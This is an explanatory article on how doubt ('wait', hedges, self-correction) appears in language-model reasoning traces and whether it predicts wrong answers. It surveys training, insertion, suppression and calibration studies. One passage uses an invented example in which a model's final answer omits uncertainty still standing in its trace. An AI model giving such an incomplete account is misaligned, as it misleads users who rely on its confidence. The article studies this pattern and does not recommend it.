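# Doubt in the reasoning of language models and confidence in their final answers

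## What are reasoning traces, and how does doubt show up in them?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write an extended working text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The final answer is the text addressed to the user after the trace ends. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 appeared in 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with open weights, so anyone could read its traces in full. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes traces as "streams of synthetic text".

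Many traces read like a person thinking aloud, with phrases like "wait", "hmm" and "I'm not sure", but the answer that follows often contains none of these.

The model produces the trace and answer in one continuous run, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. The trace can therefore shape the answer, but the answer need not repeat what the trace contains. A formatting convention separates the two. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used a template that put the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. The training data for a later DeepSeek model, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), still marks off the reasoning with a tag. Software can use the tag to split the trace from the answer, and a product may then show its user the whole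 trace, a summary or none of it.

### What the training rewards

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, shows the training in its barest form. For each question the training program samples 16 outputs from the model and gives each a reward. An accuracy reward depends on whether the final answer matches a known solution, or whether submitted code passes its tests. A format reward depends on whether the reasoning sits inside its tags. The program then compares each output with its group:

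advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely, with a small penalty for drifting from a reference version of the model. Suppose that all 16 outputs have the right format, 4 have the right answer, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. The advantage applies to the whole output, so an "I'm not sure" in a correct solution gets the same credit as the algebra next to it, whether or not the doubt was justified.

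Guo and colleagues left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human-defined patterns would limit what the model could find. Such a reward can still change the wording of the reasoning. If "wait" tends to come before a useful recheck, correct outputs will contain it more often and training will favour it. But the reward does not measure whether a doubt was warranted or whether the answer mentioned it.

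R1 itself went through a longer training process, parts of which acted directly on the trace. The long version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists a reward for the share of words in the target language and a safety score that covers both trace and answer. The helpfulness score covers only the final summary. Before reinforcement learning began, human annotators also rewrote a set of traces in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more in the same style, so some of the thinking-aloud manner is an editorial choice. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, cautions that its human-like patterns may owe much to data curation and fine-tuning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes from the training histories of open models that the word "wait" comes mostly from the training data.

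### Four things that pass for doubt

The easiest way to measure doubt in a trace is to count words like "wait", which some uncertainty measures treat as doubt, as Kou and colleagues note. Such a count mixes up four different things.

An admission of uncertainty says or implies that the model may be wrong or lacks information. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, publish an example from Qwen3-4B-Think, a small open-weight reasoning model. The problem concerns a figure skater who faces north and spins 2,250 degrees to her right. The trace correctly reduces this to a 90-degree turn, gives west, gives east on a recheck, and then reads: "Wait, now I'm confused. Which is it?" (She faces east. The model got it wrong.)

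A hesitation marker is a word, such as "wait", "but" or "alternatively", that looks like a pause or a change of mind, though the reasoning may not change after it. In a sample trace from the R1 training data, on a problem about a sum of square roots, one "Wait" introduces the remark that 17² is 289, a fact the calculation had just used.

In self-correction, a model changes a step in its reasoning. For example, when asked to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, Qwen3-4B-Think grouped the terms one way and got −50, then another way and got −51. It rechecked the second grouping, found a miscount and corrected it, which left −50 as the answer.

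A confirming check leaves the step unchanged and adds support for it. The same model solved 2⁸ = 4ˣ, got x = 4, and verified by substitution that both sides equal 256. It then wrote "Wait, let me make sure I didn't make a mistake" and repeated the verification. A method that counts words like "wait" would classify this as hesitation, although the result is better supported by the end of the passage.

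Researchers who label traces have had to write rules for these boundaries. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a paper on training an efficient reasoning model, reserves "verification" for checking a result already computed and "backtracking" for steps that reverse course. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which concerns inference to the best explanation, instructs its annotating model to ignore simple contrast words unless they signal an actual correction. A widely used scheme by Gandhi and colleagues, reproduced in *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), defines backtracking more loosely, as going back either to fix a mistake or to explore another path. Under that scheme, a trace that drops a sound method to try a different one counts as backtracking even though it contains no self-correction, so two papers that both report "backtracking" may have counted different things.

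The kinds also overlap. The puzzled sentence in the skater trace is both a marker and an admission, and either may lead to a correction a line later. Most large studies use another language model to do the sorting, with mixed reliability. Nyandwi and colleagues compared the labels of their main judge, GPT-4o, with those of three other models on 600 traces. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when two judges always agree), was 0.71 to 0.79 for admissions of uncertainty and 0.53 to 0.82 for self-correction. Kou and colleagues found that an automated judge's labels for revisions showed the opposite trend from human labels. Claims about how often models correct themselves therefore deserve more suspicion when only a model did the labelling.

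### Settled doubt and standing doubt

After sorting the words, we still need to know what became of the doubt by the end of the trace to tell whether a reader of the answer has missed anything. Doubt is resolved if the trace later settles it, for instance by a successful check, and unresolved if it still stands when the trace ends. Unreported doubt is unresolved doubt that the final answer does not mention.

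An invented example shows the difference. A user asks how many days after 20 February 2028 the date 10 March 2028 falls. In one run the model produces this trace:

> Is 2028 a leap year? I'm not sure. Wait, leap years divide by 4, and 2028 / 4 = 507 exactly. It isn't a century year either, so February has 29 days. That's 9 days to the 29th and 10 more in March, which makes 19.

In another run it produces this one:

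> I'm not sure whether 2028 is a leap year. The count is 19 if it is and 18 if it isn't. I'll go with 19.

Both runs end with the same answer: "10 March 2028 is 19 days after 20 February 2028."

The unqualified answer is appropriate in the run with the division, because the division settled the doubt about the leap year. A caveat would wrongly suggest that something was still uncertain. In the run without the division, the trace contains another possible answer, 18, and no reason for preferring 19. A reader who knew this would check whether 2028 is a leap year before booking anything. The answer omits this uncertainty, which a short clause could have conveyed ("assuming 2028 is a leap year, which I haven't checked").

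Both answers are correct, so an accuracy reward would give them the same score, and the unchecked run's omission is not a factual error. Counting hesitation markers would misidentify which trace had unresolved doubt, because the only "wait" is in the trace that settled its doubt. "Resolved" describes what happened in the trace and does not guarantee that the answer is correct. If the division had contained an error, the doubt would still have been resolved, but the answer would have been wrong.

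Real traces are messier. In one that Nyandwi and colleagues print, again from Qwen3-4B-Think, the model expresses confusion over a formula that fails when x = 0, then resolves the doubt cleanly by rederiving the angle another way and getting the same result. In another, it looks for the smallest integer at which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is a real number. It correctly finds 1, then asserts that "the correct answer" is 3, though nothing in the question indicates this. It raises the possibility that the problem or the solution is faulty, suggests that the original problem was different, and answers 3. In an intermediate case, a question asks about a "straw effect" after a passage that defines a "sucker effect". The trace flags a probable translation slip, checks that option A fits the definition given, and settles on A as the likely intended answer. By then the choice of A has good support, but the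 translation slip is still unconfirmed.

Two questions recur in the rest of the subject: whether answers reached with more doubt are wrong more often, and whether the final answer conveys that doubt to the reader. If doubt in the trace predicts error, leaving it out of the answer deprives the reader of a useful warning. Otherwise, the reader loses little and may even be better off.

### Measuring doubt and confidence

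The usual measure of how well doubt predicts error is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two wrong answers have doubt scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and two right ones have 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines AUROC as the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, which is the same quantity with the scale reversed.

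A high AUROC may reflect only the difficulty of the questions, because hard questions can lead to both more hedging and more mistakes. The researchers rule out this explanation with a within-question comparison, in which they sample several traces for the same question and check whether the doubtful ones end in wrong answers more often.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and 70 are right, it is well calibrated at that level; if 50 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. Expected calibration error averages these gaps over all levels of confidence, weighted by the number of answers at each. If half the answers have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% for both, the error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or 5 points. Halving every confidence score can make calibration much worse without changing the AUROC,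 which depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Nyandwi and colleagues use "confidence calibration" differently, as a yes-or-no label for whether the certainty expressed in a trace fits the strength of its reasoning.

"Confidence" itself has at least three meanings in this literature, and a single answer can score differently on each:

- **Decisiveness** is how certain a passage sounds to a reader, from 0 to 1. "It is 19" might score 0.95 and "probably 19, though I haven't checked" 0.6. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, have a language model assign the scores after showing it examples based on human ratings.
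- **Internal confidence** is an estimate of the model's certainty that does not rely on its words about itself. It may come from the probabilities of the tokens, from the hidden states (the numbers inside the network as it runs), or from repeated sampling. In the sampling method of Gani and colleagues, the model continues the trace ten times from the same point. If seven continuations agree with the original step, the confidence in that step is 0.7.
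- **Stated confidence** is what the model gives when someone asks how sure it is, for example "85%". Yoon and colleagues had models pick one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

A model can also abstain, which goes further than giving a lower confidence score. It declines to give a definite answer by saying it does not know, adding a caveat or asking for missing information.

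Gani and colleagues compare a model's words with its internal confidence by scoring the faithfulness of each step in the trace as 1 − |D − C|, where D is decisiveness (how certain the words sound) and C is internal confidence. A step with a decisiveness of 0.95 and an internal confidence of 0.7 scores 0.75. The formula doesn't include accuracy, so a model that sounds 90% sure, has an internal confidence of 90% and is right half the time gets a perfect faithfulness score, even though its calibration is off by 40 points.

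## Does a model that writes "wait" reconsider its answer?

Two papers from January 2025 drew attention to the word "wait" in reasoning traces. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, "wait" and similar words became several times more frequent, and Guo and colleagues described an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-evaluate its own steps. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, then used "Wait" to make it reason for longer. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains that when the model tries to close its trace, the software suppresses the end-of-thinking marker and appends "Wait", so the model continues reasoning. The score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, rose from 50% to 57%, or about two more problems.

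Both results suggest that a model that writes "wait" goes back over its work, and that this helps. Later tests of the s1 method are less encouraging. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that appending "Wait" sometimes raised accuracy, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect. The answers to most problems barely changed, and the models often repeated what they had already written. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports a similar test on a newer model, a version of Qwen3.5-4B that had learned to reason within a fixed token budget. Appending "Wait" made the model use more tokens but did not restore the benefit of longer reasoning.

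### Where the word comes from

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more accurate without making it write "wait" more often. This suggests that the training doesn't always teach models to reconsider, or that "wait" isn't a reliable sign that they do. Kou and colleagues counted the word before and after training in 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, one trained only to continue text. The base models hardly used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the runs. One of the trained models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, reached 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. In the remaining run, Qwen3-4B ended at 0.29 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here."

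Models usually learn to write "wait" from their training data. The developers of OLMo-3, a fully open model, released checkpoints from every stage of training, which show when the word appeared. The model wrote it 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Fine-tuning on such traces also introduced the word in 13 of 14 models whose base versions lacked it. The other model began sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. These comparisons link the word to a stage of training, not to particular documents, but the pattern is consistent across model families.

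If a model already writes "wait", whether reinforcement learning makes the word more or less frequent depends on the training recipe. In the OLMo-3 run that started from the base model, the rate rose from 4.9 to 17.0 and ended at 12.4. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 traces to make it write "wait", which brought the rate to 7.52. Their own reinforcement learning then eliminated the word, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A repeat with a longer token limit gave nearly the same result, so pressure to write shorter answers does not explain why the word disappeared.

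How often a model writes "wait" is weak evidence of how carefully it works. Qwen3-8B writes it 3.93 times per 1,000 tokens and the newer Qwen3.8-27B 0.91 times, but this doesn't show that the newer model checks itself a quarter as often.

A model's use of "wait" can also change during training. Kou and colleagues compared OLMo-3's solutions to one problem at three points in its training. The traces were of roughly similar length, but "wait" occurred 10 times in the first, 16 in the second and 36 in the third. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", which questions a result, while the final model also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already right. Over the whole test set, by a judge model's estimate, a revision followed within two sentences of a "wait" 51% of the time before reinforcement learning and 42% after it. That would mean the word became less closely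 linked to a change of mind, but the estimate is shaky because the same judge's labels for revisions showed the opposite trend from human labels.

### Inserting "Wait," after a correct step

Counts cannot show whether "wait" causes a revision or merely tends to appear near one, so Kou and colleagues inserted the word themselves. They collected 300 points in OLMo-3's traces where a judge model rated the last step correct and OLMo-3 had originally continued without revising it. At each point they added "Wait,", a similar opener, the neutral word "Next," or nothing, and had OLMo-3 write four continuations of each version.

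They then measured revision in two ways. In one, a judge model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) read the first three sentences of each continuation, with the inserted word removed, and decided whether they revised the step. The shares it labelled as revisions were:

| Inserted text | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| "Next," | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| "Okay," | 4.4% | 5.4% |
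| "Hmm," | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| "Hold on," | 13.3% | 21.3% |
| "Wait," | 11.7% | 20.8% |

By this measure, "Wait," produced more revisions than "Next," at every stage, and the gap grew from 6.7 to 15.3 points. "Hold on," produced as many revisions as "Wait,", so the effect is not limited to one word. The gap was 36.2 points in the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which never writes "wait" in its own solutions. That model may have learned from ordinary text what tends to follow the word.

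For the other measure, a program applied a fixed rule, without a judge, to check whether the continuation gave a different value for the quantity in the last step. Only 128 of the 300 points contained an equation that the program could use. At those points, values changed 1.2 percentage points less often after "Wait," than after "Next,", with an uncertainty range from −4.5 to 2.0, so there was no detectable difference. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate was 3.8% after either word.

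Both measures could be right, because they capture different events. Suppose a model has just computed 12 × 15 = 180 and continues, "Let me redo this: 12 × 10 is 120, 12 × 5 is 60, so 180." The rule would register no change because the value is the same, but a judge might well call the passage a revision because the model reworked the step. The test used steps that were already correct, so a sound recheck should end at the same number. On this reading, an inserted "Wait," prompts the model to recheck the step but seldom changes the result.

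Both the rule and the judge also performed poorly when checked. The rule flagged only 28 of the 349 continuations that the judge labelled as revisions. When a larger model examined 50 continuations that the rule had flagged, it confirmed a changed value in only 5. The rule also missed all 19 of the judge-labelled revisions in which the larger model found a changed value. In a test on 40 continuations, the judge caught about 27% of the revisions that human annotators identified. Kou and colleagues call the insertion test inconclusive, and the finding of "no changed values" deserves no more weight than the finding of "more revisions".

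### Planting an error and watching for the word

Researchers can also insert a mistake and check whether the model writes "wait", which is easier to score than inserting "wait" and checking for a revision. Kou and colleagues took correct partial solutions, made a copy of each with one arithmetic error, and had OLMo-3 continue both. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences for 47.1% of the flawed versions and 19.9% of the correct ones. After reinforcement learning, those rates rose to 73.7% and 25.4%.

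Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, summarises such pairs with a sensitivity score:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, so a d′ of 0 means that the word appears equally often with and without an error. Training raised d′ for "wait" from 0.77 to 1.29, making the word a better error signal, though it also appeared more often when there was no error. The team had predicted that the word would lose its meaning as it became more common. The change was specific to reinforcement learning from the base model. In the OLMo-3 versions that were fine-tuned first, the results for revision markers as a group hardly changed.

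von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran a broader version of this experiment on nine open-weight models of 2025, among them QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning and several distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. They used only problems that every model had solved: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They cut each trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and tampered with it in one of seven ways. Some changes were hostile, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Others were noise, such as random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Two were meant to be harmless: a step written by another model, and a paraphrase of the whole trace so far. The original model then continued eight times from each altered trace, and a success meant at least five correct answers out of eight.

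The models usually recovered from the tampering. Larger models did better, and early damage did more harm. After most kinds of tampering, phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" became more common and the traces grew longer, in some cases by more than 200%. The paraphrase, which was supposed to be harmless, instead suppressed these phrases, shortened the traces and lowered accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is a central mechanism of recovery.

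The experiment and the planted arithmetic errors together establish a weaker claim, that doubtful phrases respond to the state of the reasoning. "Wait" appears more often after a mistake, which would not happen if the model wrote it at random. The loss of accuracy after paraphrasing is harder to interpret, because paraphrasing removed more than doubtful phrases. In a published example, the original trace begins "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" and soon reaches a "Hmm", while the paraphrase reads like a textbook solution. Paraphrasing also rewrote everything up to the cut, while the other six changes altered a single step. The loss of accuracy could come from the missing doubt, the unfamiliar style or the amount of replaced text.

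### Before and after the answer settles

A "wait" in the middle of an unsolved problem may look the same as one after the solution. To distinguish them, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, tracked how likely the model was to give the correct answer at each point. They cut the trace short, prompted for an answer and measured the probability of the correct one. In traces that ended correctly, this probability tended to jump at one point instead of climbing steadily. Hwang and colleagues located the jump by comparing the average probability over four steps with the average over the next four and finding where the difference was largest.

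They call a "wait" before the jump a *rethink* and one after it a *recall*. A typical rethink begins "Wait, but in this case ..." and takes the reasoning in a new direction. A typical recall begins "Wait, but let me double-check ..." and rechecks a solution the model has already reached. The labels depend only on position, so "Wait, that's interesting. So ..." counts as a rethink if it comes before the jump, even though it reconsiders nothing.

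The split helps to explain the mixed results of s1. Hwang and colleagues compared two models built on the Qwen2.5 family: s1.1-32B, a successor to s1 trained on about 1,000 examples, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on about 800,000. The s1.1 model wrote about 1.5 times as many "waits" before the jump, but a "wait" in the R1 model was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 points in the probability of the correct answer. Training on a small set of examples seems to teach a model to write "wait" more easily than it teaches the productive step that should follow. Hwang and colleagues suggest that appending "Wait" works by adding attempts until one of them triggers a jump. That would fit the occasional gains and the many repeated answers, but their analysis is correlational and they did not test this explanation.

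Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point after which a model's answer no longer changes, whether right or wrong. After each sentence of a reasoning trace, they closed the trace, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's answer and its confidence. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest single rise in confidence. If confidence after successive sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the fourth sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the boundary is usually easy to find.

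Models often reach a point early in the trace after which further reasoning has little influence on the answer that researchers can extract. Google's gemma-4-26B reached this point after 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the test set, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The rest of the trace still contained plenty of hedging and rechecking.

Scalena and colleagues checked this by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. At 50% corruption, the figures were 27% and 72%. The model had some advantage when the later text was corrupted, because it could still read the intact reasoning that had led to the answer. Even so, corrupting half of the later numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers, so the later text has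 some effect.

Models do reconsider before the boundary, the point where the final answer settles. In many of its traces, gpt-oss-20b first reached a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69, and later dropped it. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Scalena and colleagues documented hedging words only for the text after the boundary, but the rethinks in *Oops, Wait* show that "wait" is also common before it. A model that writes "wait" may therefore be replacing its answer or rereading one that it will keep.

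Two features of the method limit this result. Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, where the trace might matter even less. Also, forcing an answer shows only what the model would say if it had to stop there. Later checking might still serve another purpose, such as adjusting the model's confidence, a possibility they raise. This matters here because a check can settle a doubt about an answer without changing it.

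### Taking the words away

If a model needs to write "wait" to reconsider, it should do worse when it can't write the word. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "alternatively", "check" and "maybe". At each step, they lowered these words' scores so far that the model would almost never choose them.

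Accuracy in mathematics fell little, if at all. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B went from 66.7% to 68.0% with traces 31% shorter, Phi-4-reasoning-plus from 59.3% to 62.7%, and Qwen3-32B from 66.7% to 64.4%. The gains may be partly due to the scoring, since a trace that ran past 32,768 tokens counted as wrong and shorter traces are less likely to hit the limit. QwQ-32B's gain amounts to two more correct answers in 150 attempts. Accuracy fell more on questions about images, with Kimi-VL dropping from 34.8% to 27.5% on one test while its traces shrank by 60%.

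The behaviour continued after the words were banned. In one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B still found that one of its solutions did not fit the original equation and discarded it, without announcing a pause. A trace with no "wait" can therefore contain a genuine correction, and the evidence from models that never picked up the word also suggests this.

Hwang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they suppressed words associated with wrong answers. Averaged over three test sets, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B dropped from 81.0% to 77.3% and QwQ-32B from 74.7% to 70.1%. But their list for QwQ-32B consisted of "alternatively" and the ordinary words "this", "if", "in" and "the". Suppressing those ordinary words interferes with almost any sentence, so the loss is little evidence about the effect of hesitation.

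*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) supports the milder result. Penalising eight hesitation words in the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens each, with little loss of accuracy. In the same study, inserting a single "wait" raised the probability of another about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. Five "waits" in a row may therefore reflect one moment of trouble, or none, rather than five. All three suppression studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may depend on these words to a different degree.

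### What one "wait" is worth

The planted-error test allows a rough estimate of how often "wait" follows a mistake. Suppose that one step in ten contains an error and that "wait" appears at the rates measured for OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning. Of 1,000 steps, 100 are flawed, and "wait" follows about 74 of them. It also follows about 229 of the 900 sound steps. The chance of an error just before a "wait" is therefore 74 in 303, or 24%, compared with 10% for all steps. Where the word does not appear, the chance falls to about 4%. A "wait" is thus a reason to recheck the preceding step, though that step will be sound about three times in four. The estimate depends on the assumed error rate and on results from one 7-billion-parameter model with simple arithmetic slips, and the figures would differ for a model that writes "wait" more freely.

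A "wait" also concerns a step in the reasoning rather than the final answer. It makes the answer more trustworthy when it leads the model to fix a mistake, but usually leaves the answer unchanged when it comes after the answer has settled. Readers can't tell which has happened from the word alone, but they often can from the sentences after it, if those contain a new value, a new method or an independent check that agrees. If they contain only another "wait", the model has just produced a familiar phrase, and any earlier doubt is still unresolved.

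## Do answers reached with more doubt turn out wrong more often?

Across a mixed set of questions, answers that follow hesitant reasoning are wrong more often than answers that follow confident reasoning, in both small open-weight models and large commercial ones. The reason is less clear. A model may produce hesitant text because the current attempt has gone wrong or because the question is hard. If the question is the cause, a second attempt that happens to contain no hesitation is no more likely to be right than a hesitant one.

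### Doubt and error across many questions

Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, had GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro label what teachers were doing in transcripts of mathematics lessons, such as restating a pupil's idea or pressing for a reason, and briefly explain each label. They compared 30,300 labels with those of trained educators and found that the explanations of wrong labels were five times more likely to rely on hedges such as "might" and "could". A classifier given only the explanations identified most of the wrong labels. The models wrote these explanations on request to justify their labels, so the explanations are closer to a final answer than to a reasoning trace.

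Nyandwi and colleagues looked at traces. They tested 15 open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, eight of them reasoning models and seven not. Eight of the 15 handled text only and seven also handled images. Each group answered questions from three test sets, which gave 15,282 responses in total. GPT-4o then judged whether each response showed each of nine behaviours, including admitting uncertainty and correcting an earlier step. To relate a behaviour b to accuracy, the team defined a measure called Behavioral Lift:

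Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

In the text models, answers were right 51.4% of the time when the response admitted uncertainty and 65.3% of the time when it did not. This difference, called the lift, was −13.9 points. It was −16.1 points in the models that handle images, and −23.2 points in a smaller check on seven frontier models from five providers, using 198 graduate-level science questions. The pattern therefore extends to stronger models, but that check covered only their visible responses, not their reasoning traces.

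Reasoning models also admit uncertainty three to seven times as often as the models without reasoning training:

| Test set | Responses admitting uncertainty: reasoning models | Others | Accuracy: reasoning models | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles (visual logic) | 85.1% | 27.5% | 36.5% | 29.7% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.6% | 7.2% | 77.5% | 66.6% |
| MMMU (knowledge with images) | 68.9% | 10.6% | 59.2% | 52.4% |
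| LogiQA2 (logic) | 25.0% | 3.9% | 54.1% | 58.4% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 43.5% | 8.1% | 81.4% | 74.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 52.8% | 10.2% | 51.4% | 51.5% |

The increase in doubt has little to do with the gain in accuracy. On LogiQA2, the reasoning models admitted uncertainty six times as often and scored lower. Part of the increase comes from longer responses, which have more room for doubtful remarks, but most of the difference remained when Nyandwi and colleagues compared responses of similar length. The difference also appears before reinforcement learning. The version of OLMo-3-7B fine-tuned to reason at length admitted uncertainty in 33.1% of responses, compared with 1.0% for the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. This fits the earlier evidence that models learn to write "wait" mostly from their training data.

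Most responses with doubt came from reasoning models and most responses without it came from other models, so the pooled lift partly compares the two kinds of model. Computed separately, the lift among text models was −14.5 for reasoning models and −24.4 for the others. Among image models, it was −30.2 for reasoning models and −24.8 for the others. All four figures are further from zero than the pooled ones, so pooling made doubt look like a weaker sign of error than it was within either kind of model.

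### How difficulty can produce the pattern

Mixing easy and hard questions can create a link between doubt and wrong answers that doesn't exist within either group. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 90% accuracy and shows doubt in 20% of the traces. It answers 100 hard questions with 50% accuracy and shows doubt in 80%. Within each group, doubtful and confident traces are equally likely to end in a right answer. When the groups are combined, 58% of doubtful traces end in a right answer, compared with 82% of confident ones, because most of the doubtful traces come from hard questions.

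| | With doubt | Right | Without doubt | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 20 | 18 | 80 | 72 |
| Hard questions | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| All questions | 100 | 58 | 100 | 82 |

Across easy and hard questions together, answers reached with doubt are correct 58% of the time, compared with 82% for answers reached without it. Doubt would predict wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.64 (counting ties as half), clearly better than guessing. But once we know whether a question is easy or hard, doubt doesn't help predict whether the answer is wrong.

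Some of the data fit the idea that harder questions lead to both more doubt and more wrong answers. In the table of test sets, the reasoning models expressed uncertainty most often on VisualPuzzles, where their accuracy was also lowest. When Nyandwi and colleagues tested different sizes of one reasoning model, Qwen3-VL, on MathVista, the share of responses expressing uncertainty fell from 66.7% at 2 billion parameters to 43.7% at 32 billion. The same questions were easier for the larger models. But the kind of task also affects how much doubt a model expresses, because the reasoning models expressed uncertainty least often on LogiQA2, where their accuracy was only 54.1%.

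Trace length is another possible confound, because a longer trace will contain more hedges even if every paragraph is equally hesitant. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) reanalysed published traces from six open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120b. On H-ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from coloured grids, traces that ended in wrong answers were longer than those that ended in right ones. The gap was 1.5 to 3.1 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale in the four models with the most data. A raw count of hedges would therefore make the wrong traces look more doubtful than they are.

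Wang therefore counted hesitation markers per 1,000 characters and used a regression to control for trace length, model and puzzle. Wrong H-ARC traces still had 0.43 more markers per 1,000 characters than right ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0007). On Cortes, a set of questions about relations between things, the estimated difference was larger, at 0.82, but the uncertainty range ran from 0.82 fewer markers to 2.45 more. Each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes, so it remains unclear whether wrong traces have more markers there too.

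Holding the puzzle constant does not fully control for difficulty. Each model attempted each puzzle once, so the regression compares one model's failure with another model's success. If a puzzle is unusually hard for QwQ-32B but not for gpt-oss-120b, extra hedging by QwQ-32B could still reflect difficulty. The marker list also included "wait" and "actually", which often introduce a correction or a routine check.

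### Several attempts at the same question

Comparing one model's answers to the same question is a cleaner test. Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces from Qwen3-4B-Think for each of 250 problems in MATH-500. For each problem where some traces admitted uncertainty and others did not, they subtracted the accuracy of the confident traces from that of the doubtful ones. For example, if four of five doubtful traces are right (80%) and two of three confident ones are right (67%), the problem contributes +13 points. The average over 222 problems was +0.6 points, with a 95% uncertainty range from −2.1 to +3.4. A version of the model that handles images gave −1.7 points on MathVista. Both results are too close to zero to count as a difference.

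In these two models, an admission of uncertainty was almost no help in predicting whether that particular attempt had failed. Doubt was more informative in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has no reasoning training. Its doubtful responses were right 9.4 points less often than its confident responses to the same problem (range 2.8 to 16.8). Doubt may be more informative in a model that seldom expresses it, but the evidence for this is thin because the instruction-tuned model that handles images showed almost no difference.

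An earlier study suggests the opposite for reasoning models. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 responses per question from two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 70 and 14 billion parameters. They counted hedges ("perhaps", "maybe", "might") and what they call thinking markers ("wait", "however", "alternatively", "hmm"), divided each count by the length of the response, and compared right and wrong responses to the same question. Averaged over questions, the wrong responses had a higher density of both. Difficulty can't explain this, because each comparison is between responses from the same model to the same question.

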